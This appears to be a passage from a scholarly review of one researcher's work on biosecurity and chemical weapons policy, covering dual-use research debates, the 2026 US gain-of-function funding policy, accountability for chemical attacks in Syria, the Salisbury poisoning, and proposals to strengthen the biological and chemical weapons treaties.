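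The article is vaguer about what should replace the dilemma. The authors say that dual use concerns everyone from funders to publishers, and that it involves the way countries pay for and oversee science, including the growth of biodefence research. They mention a scheme by Kelle, Edwards's supervisor, that identifies five points at which someone could intervene, such as the lead scientist or the research premises, and matches them with measures ranging from raising awareness to international agreements. But they do not explain how to decide which research deserves support, or who should decide, so NSABB members who agreed with the article could still have been unsure how to vote.

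Evans comes closer to offering a method. Supporters of the H5N1 work said it would help with vaccines. Evans points out that this benefit depends on whether companies can make enough vaccine, whether it reaches the countries where a pandemic is likely to start, and whether health systems there can detect outbreaks. A funder could examine all three conditions before an experiment begins. If they are not met, the promised benefit is much smaller, however good the science is.

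### Later work on responsibility

Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, made a related criticism of Miller and Selgelid after years of fieldwork among synthetic biologists and security specialists. They objected to the suggestion that an outsider could easily misuse published research. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and cannot get from reading a paper, and weapons programmes also need teams and organisations. Revill also wrote a 2014 article with Jefferson on tacit knowledge and biological weapons. Edwards and colleagues wanted a broader view of dual use, whereas Marris and colleagues thought that the existing fears were misplaced and, as Marris and Rose had already argued, exaggerated.

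The dilemma framing is still in use. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, a 2025 article about Latin America, presents dual use as a problem for individual researchers, who must weigh the ethics of their work and look for less risky ways to get the same benefits. Williams-Jones takes a view much closer to Edwards's in *When Intent Isn't Enough*, a May 2026 essay. He argues that researchers, institutions, funders and governments share responsibility because none of them controls how knowledge spreads, and that the ethical questions rarely come up in a single decision. He still expects researchers to think about foreseeable risks when they design a study or share data.

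### US policy in 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for a whole category of work, which it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The category covers research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or changing which hosts it infects. An independent body must first review any research that might meet this definition. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". It replaces a 2024 policy and older oversight rules dating back to 2012. The H5N1 experiments would very probably have fallen under the ban.

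This partly answers Edwards's political objection, because the government has decided in advance not to fund certain research, rather than asking a board what to do with the results. But the system still depends on scientists recognising the problem. Lead researchers must judge their own projects and declare in writing whether the work meets the definition. Funding agencies check these declarations, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

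The ban does not cover private funding, though institutions that take federal life sciences money must report any privately funded research of this kind. The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions and until mid-January 2027 to put their remaining rules in place. A suspension of such research under a May 2025 executive order remains in force until the guidance and the review system are ready.

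Scientists have had mixed reactions to the policy. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, the infectious disease centre that Osterholm directs at the University of Minnesota. Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The vagueness is a serious weakness because the system starts with each researcher applying the definition to their own work.

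## Chemical weapons in Syria and proposals to strengthen the treaties

The problem in Syria was how to hold anyone responsible for chemical attacks that had already happened, whereas the bird flu dispute was about research that someone might misuse.

Allegations of chemical attacks in the civil war began in 2012. The deadliest attack, on Ghouta near Damascus in August 2013, killed hundreds of people and injured thousands. The following month, the US and Russia reached a deal under which Syria joined the CWC and gave up its declared weapons. But chlorine attacks continued, and in April 2017 a nerve agent attack hit the town of Khan Shaykhun.

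In *The politics of international chemical weapon justice*, Edwards and Cacciatori (2018) asked why governments had condemned these attacks almost unanimously but made so little progress in holding the perpetrators to account. Mattia Cacciatori was a doctoral student at Bath when the two began writing together. He studied the prosecution of sitting heads of state for international crimes, which was the difficulty in the case of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad.

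The article describes how official bodies dealt with the issue between 2011 and 2017, using UN reports, Security Council records, diplomats' statements and press coverage. The table lists the main bodies that have dealt with the attacks, including one formed after the article was published.

| Body | Role in Syria | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Secretary-General's investigation (2013) | Establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons | Could not say who |
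| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission (from 2014) | The same, for later attacks | Could not say who |
| International Criminal Court | Could have tried individuals | Russia and China vetoed a referral in May 2014 |
| Joint UN-OPCW investigation (2015–2017) | Identify those responsible | Excluded Ghouta; Russia blocked its renewal |
| UN evidence-gathering body for Syria (from 2016) | Prepare files for future trials | Cannot prosecute |
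| OPCW Investigation and Identification Team (from 2018) | Identify those responsible | Cannot punish |

Edwards and Cacciatori found that states disagreed about what justice was for and how to pursue it, and that every attempt at justice became tied to Syria's disarmament, the peace talks and the war. Under the 2013 deal, for example, inspectors needed the Syrian government's cooperation to remove its weapons, but that government was also the main suspect in the Ghouta attack.

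Politicians within individual countries also disagreed about means. When British MPs debated military action in August 2013, some wanted to protect the ban on chemical weapons, some to punish the regime and some to remove it, while others thought the culprits should be tried in court. In April 2017, the US fired Tomahawk missiles at a Syrian airbase after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. Edwards and Cacciatori end their analysis by comparing those strikes with the earlier international responses.

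A simpler explanation is that Russia was protecting an ally. That fits its vetoes well, but not some of its other votes. Russia supported the joint investigation when the Security Council created it in August 2015, and blocked its renewal only in October and November 2017, in the weeks before and after the investigators blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack. Russia may have expected the investigation to find nothing, so these votes aren't conclusive, but they suggest that its position depended on what each body was likely to do, which is closer to the article's account.

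The pair had defended the joint investigation while it was still under way. Edwards and Cacciatori (2016), in *Why Boris Johnson must support continued criminal investigations*, urged Britain's new foreign secretary to back an extension of its mandate or any successor. The investigation was then examining only nine of at least 116 allegations, but they supported it because it was gathering evidence for future trials that nobody would otherwise have. They doubted that the investigators could say conclusively who was to blame, but within a week the investigators had attributed two chlorine attacks to the Syrian government and a mustard gas attack to Islamic State.

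Since 2017 governments have looked for measures that a Security Council veto cannot block. In June 2018 CWC members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify perpetrators itself. In June 2023 Canada and the Netherlands took Syria to the International Court of Justice under the convention against torture, according to Small Wars Journal. That November, French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad over the August 2013 attacks, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* (2023). France's highest court annulled the warrant in July 2025 because Assad was still president when the judges issued it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syrians Lead Push to Create Global Chemical Weapons Tribunal* reported that chemical attacks featured in only a tiny fraction of about 200 war crimes investigations, mostly in Europe.

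The prospects for justice are much better in 2026 because Assad lost power in December 2024. In *Justice is finally within reach for victims of Syria's chemical weapons attacks*, the weapons scholar Gregory Koblentz sees several routes to justice opening in Syria and abroad. The 2018 article gave reason to expect roughly this, since it closely tied the chances of justice to the course of the war.

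### The chemical weapon taboo

Two years before the article, Edwards and Cacciatori (2016) questioned whether the response to Syria had strengthened the ban on chemical weapons, in *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*. Many commentators thought it had, because governments had reacted with such revulsion.

Edwards and Cacciatori started from two well-known studies of weapon taboos. The political scientist Richard Price had argued that the ban on chemical weapons had become "its own rationale", so nobody needed to reopen the debate about how inhumane the weapons were. Nina Tannenwald, who studied nuclear weapons, had likewise described a taboo as something people feel rather than reason their way to. Both saw this as a strength. Edwards and Cacciatori thought it could also be a weakness, because people who no longer discuss why a weapon is wrong may ignore borderline cases. Governments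 that want to use such weapons have an obvious reason to keep quiet about these cases, but defenders of the ban may also keep quiet for fear of making the ban less clear.

One of their examples is acid attacks on individuals, which CWC members understandably treat as a separate problem, although acid has many of the same physical effects as classic chemical warfare agents. The case that worried them most was the incapacitating agents that Biochemical Security 2030 had also examined. Because police may use some chemicals that armies may not, a government fighting an insurgency could present a military use as law enforcement. In a conflict like Syria's, where people disagree about what counts as war and what as terrorism, the police exception could gradually become a military one. Edwards and Cacciatori say institutions have "externalized" such cases, as Edwards's thesis had said of the worries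 about synthetic biology that no institution took up.

They also objected to the idea that only outcast governments find chemical weapons attractive, quoting the historian Ulf Schmidt, who found that the Allies came very close to launching large-scale chemical warfare in the Second World War. Edwards took a more conventional line on biological weapons in a commentary for The Cipher Brief, which opens by calling interest in developing them "the mark of a desperate pariah state or terrorist group".

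The 2018 article describes a ban weakening because governments can't agree on how to respond to a violation everyone can see, while the essay describes a ban weakening because nobody wants to discuss where it applies. The essay has less evidence behind it. It shows that incapacitating agents could provide cover for chemical warfare, but it gives no example of a government using them that way in a war. Syria isn't an example either, because chlorine is plainly a chemical weapon when someone drops it on a town, and the Syrian government denied using it rather than claiming that it was allowed to.

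### Salisbury and suspicious outbreaks

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in Salisbury with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. According to the University of Bath, Edwards then worked on the kind of evidence used in Parliament and public debate about the attack, and on the propaganda that now accompanies chemical and biological incidents. He also considered what the attack meant for the BWC and the OPCW's role as an investigator.

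In April 2018, the OPCW published a summary of its own analysis of the chemical used in Salisbury, at the British government's request. RUSI's *Syria and Salisbury* calls this an unusual gesture, meant to increase trust in the evidence, and argues that Russia's main aim was to destroy that trust. Two days after the summary came out, Russia's foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found substances that Russia did not use. The laboratory immediately denied this. The OPCW's analysis supported Britain's conclusion about the chemical but did not address who had used it, so even people who accepted the laboratory work could disagree about who was responsible.

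In 2018–19, Edwards was a lead investigator on a US State Department white paper with VERTIC, a charity that works on verifying compliance with treaties. The University of Bath says the project drew lessons from the response to chemical attacks in Syria to improve future international investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. It cites a 2019 paper on emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons, which Edwards wrote with Tom Hobson and A. Roessing for a national security committee.

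The comparison is useful because the two kinds of investigation share some procedures. The BWC has no inspectors, so an inquiry into a suspected biological attack would probably rely on the UN Secretary-General's power to investigate, which the UN also used in Syria in 2013. Both kinds may also need access to territory that a suspect controls. But an outbreak is harder to interpret, because most outbreaks are natural, whereas sarin in a victim's blood is strong evidence of an attack. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19, which began soon after the project ended, showed how quickly such an inquiry can become political.

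### Proposals for the two treaties

In January 2021 Edwards and five colleagues, including Dando, Crowley and Lijun Shang, presented proposals for both treaties to the UK Parliament. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* (Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2021) was aimed at the review conferences that each treaty holds about every five years. Edwards and colleagues published an updated version in April 2022 as *Meeting the Challenges of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, which states that no recommendation should be taken as the view of any one author.

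Most of the BWC proposals were meant to give the treaty more capacity. Its Implementation Support Unit, which organises meetings and helps governments carry out their obligations, had only three permanent staff, and its budget had barely changed since 2011. The proposals would give the unit a wider mandate and more money. They also included a regular process for assessing the security risks of new research, because techniques such as genome editing are dual-use. A code of conduct for scientists was proposed in 2021 to support this process. By 2022 the proposed code was a specific text, the ten-element Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines.

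Their other BWC proposals addressed gaps in how governments share information and assistance. Member states send one another yearly reports on subjects such as biodefence work and vaccine factories, but a factory licensed by another country could go unreported. They wanted better reports, voluntary exercises in which governments review one another's arrangements, and a fuller database of requests for scientific assistance and offers to provide it. They also wanted closer international coordination against deliberately spread disease, because no international body was clearly responsible for leading the response to an attack.

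The 2022 article was cautious about verification. Negotiations on a system of checks collapsed in 2001 when the US withdrew its support, and member states have disagreed ever since about whether to try again. The article predicted that the subject would return, but expressed hope that progress elsewhere would not depend on it. This was realistic, though it left the treaty without a verification system, its best-known weakness.

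The BWC's review conference in late 2022 adopted part of this programme. It gave the support unit one more post and set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group's tasks include finding ways to review new science and organise assistance. It was still negotiating in 2025.

For the CWC, the central question was what to do when members cannot agree. The authors wanted consensus wherever possible, but thought that like-minded governments should keep using the OPCW's voting procedures when it could not be reached. They feared that confidence in the ban would suffer if the OPCW failed to respond to violations. On Syria, they saw "no single pathway to justice", a view broadly in line with the later spread of cases across different courts and bodies. They called for long-term support for investigations, archives and prosecutions.

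On Novichoks, they wanted experts to keep updating the CWC's schedules, the lists of chemicals that governments have to declare. The treaty had always banned Novichoks as weapons, but its negotiators left them off the lists to avoid holding up the talks. CWC members added the type used in Salisbury, with effect from June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a similar agent. The 2021 report said only that members had added Novichoks to the lists. The 2022 article noted that the agent used on Navalny was still not listed and called for another amendment.

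The largest change between the two versions concerns incapacitating agents, which both call chemicals acting on the central nervous system. The 2021 version called on each government to halt all work on such weapons until the OPCW decided whether police could use them. That December, CWC members decided that using these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. The decision largely met Crowley's 2014 request to the OPCW and addressed the problem that Edwards and Cacciatori had called "the elephant in the room" in 2016.

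The 2022 article welcomes the decision but points out several gaps. The decision does not define the chemicals it covers, and it does not apply to darts or to drugs that act on other parts of the body. Because it refers to devices "specifically designed" to cause harm, it might not cover a general-purpose sprayer. The article therefore asks the OPCW for guidance that would define the chemicals broadly and distinguish them clearly from tear gas, which police may use.

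The vote may be a bigger problem than the wording. The decision passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, and China, Iran and Russia voted against. The authors' evidence of work on such weapons mostly concerned those three countries, so the governments the decision most needed to influence voted against it. Voting still seems better than waiting for a consensus that Russia was blocking, because the decision gives other governments a clear standard to cite. But it does less to restrain the countries that rejected it than the authors' phrase "major advance" might suggest. It is also hard to credit the authors with the result, since Australia, Switzerland and the US had led the campaign for it.

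The remaining proposals concerned riot control agents such as tear gas. One was for police to take account of human rights law and of the added health risks during the pandemic, because tear gas makes people cough and remove their masks. Another was for the OPCW to decide which delivery devices the CWC prohibits. Companies were developing drones and launchers that could spread tear gas over large areas, and in 2018 the OPCW's scientific advisers warned that someone could fill some of these systems with more dangerous chemicals. Israeli forces had used drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian protesters in Gaza that spring. The 2022 article repeated the proposal for an OPCW process on delivery devices unchanged.

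The CWC's own review conference, in May 2023, ended without an agreed final report.

### Evidence to the Cabinet Office

In March 2022 Edwards joined ten other researchers in advising the UK government on its new biological security strategy. Hobson, by then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, led the work. *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy* (Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, 2022) called above all for a national body to coordinate policy. A parliamentary committee had recommended a national biosecurity centre in December 2020, but the government rejected the recommendation.

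The committee had focused on laboratory safety, disease surveillance and the national risk assessment. Hobson and colleagues gave more weight to assessing new technology and to involving people outside government. Their proposed body would have a steering committee, a reporting office and an office for industry and researchers. One working group would develop and review the strategy, and others would follow particular technologies. The body would also help assess the security of research projects from start to finish, rather than only once. Hobson and colleagues also asked for much more security education for scientists, regular horizon scans like the one Edwards had joined in 2017, and an independent review of how the government had carried out its 2018 strategy.

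This proposal is the most practical answer in Edwards's joint work to a problem he had described in his thesis, where British departments discussed synthetic biology without anyone taking lasting responsibility for it. In the submission, the researchers say who would sit on the new body, but not whether it could make a department act or stop a project. Without some power like this, it could produce good reports that departments were free to ignore. The strategy the government published in June 2023 created a Biosecurity Leadership Council, which includes industry and academics, but did not create the body the researchers had designed.

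Edwards appears to have published no substantive view on AI. The subject comes up in these texts only when the submission quotes a World Health Organization draft that lists "artificial intelligence" among the fields converging with the life sciences, and when the 2016 essay briefly mentions autonomous weapons.
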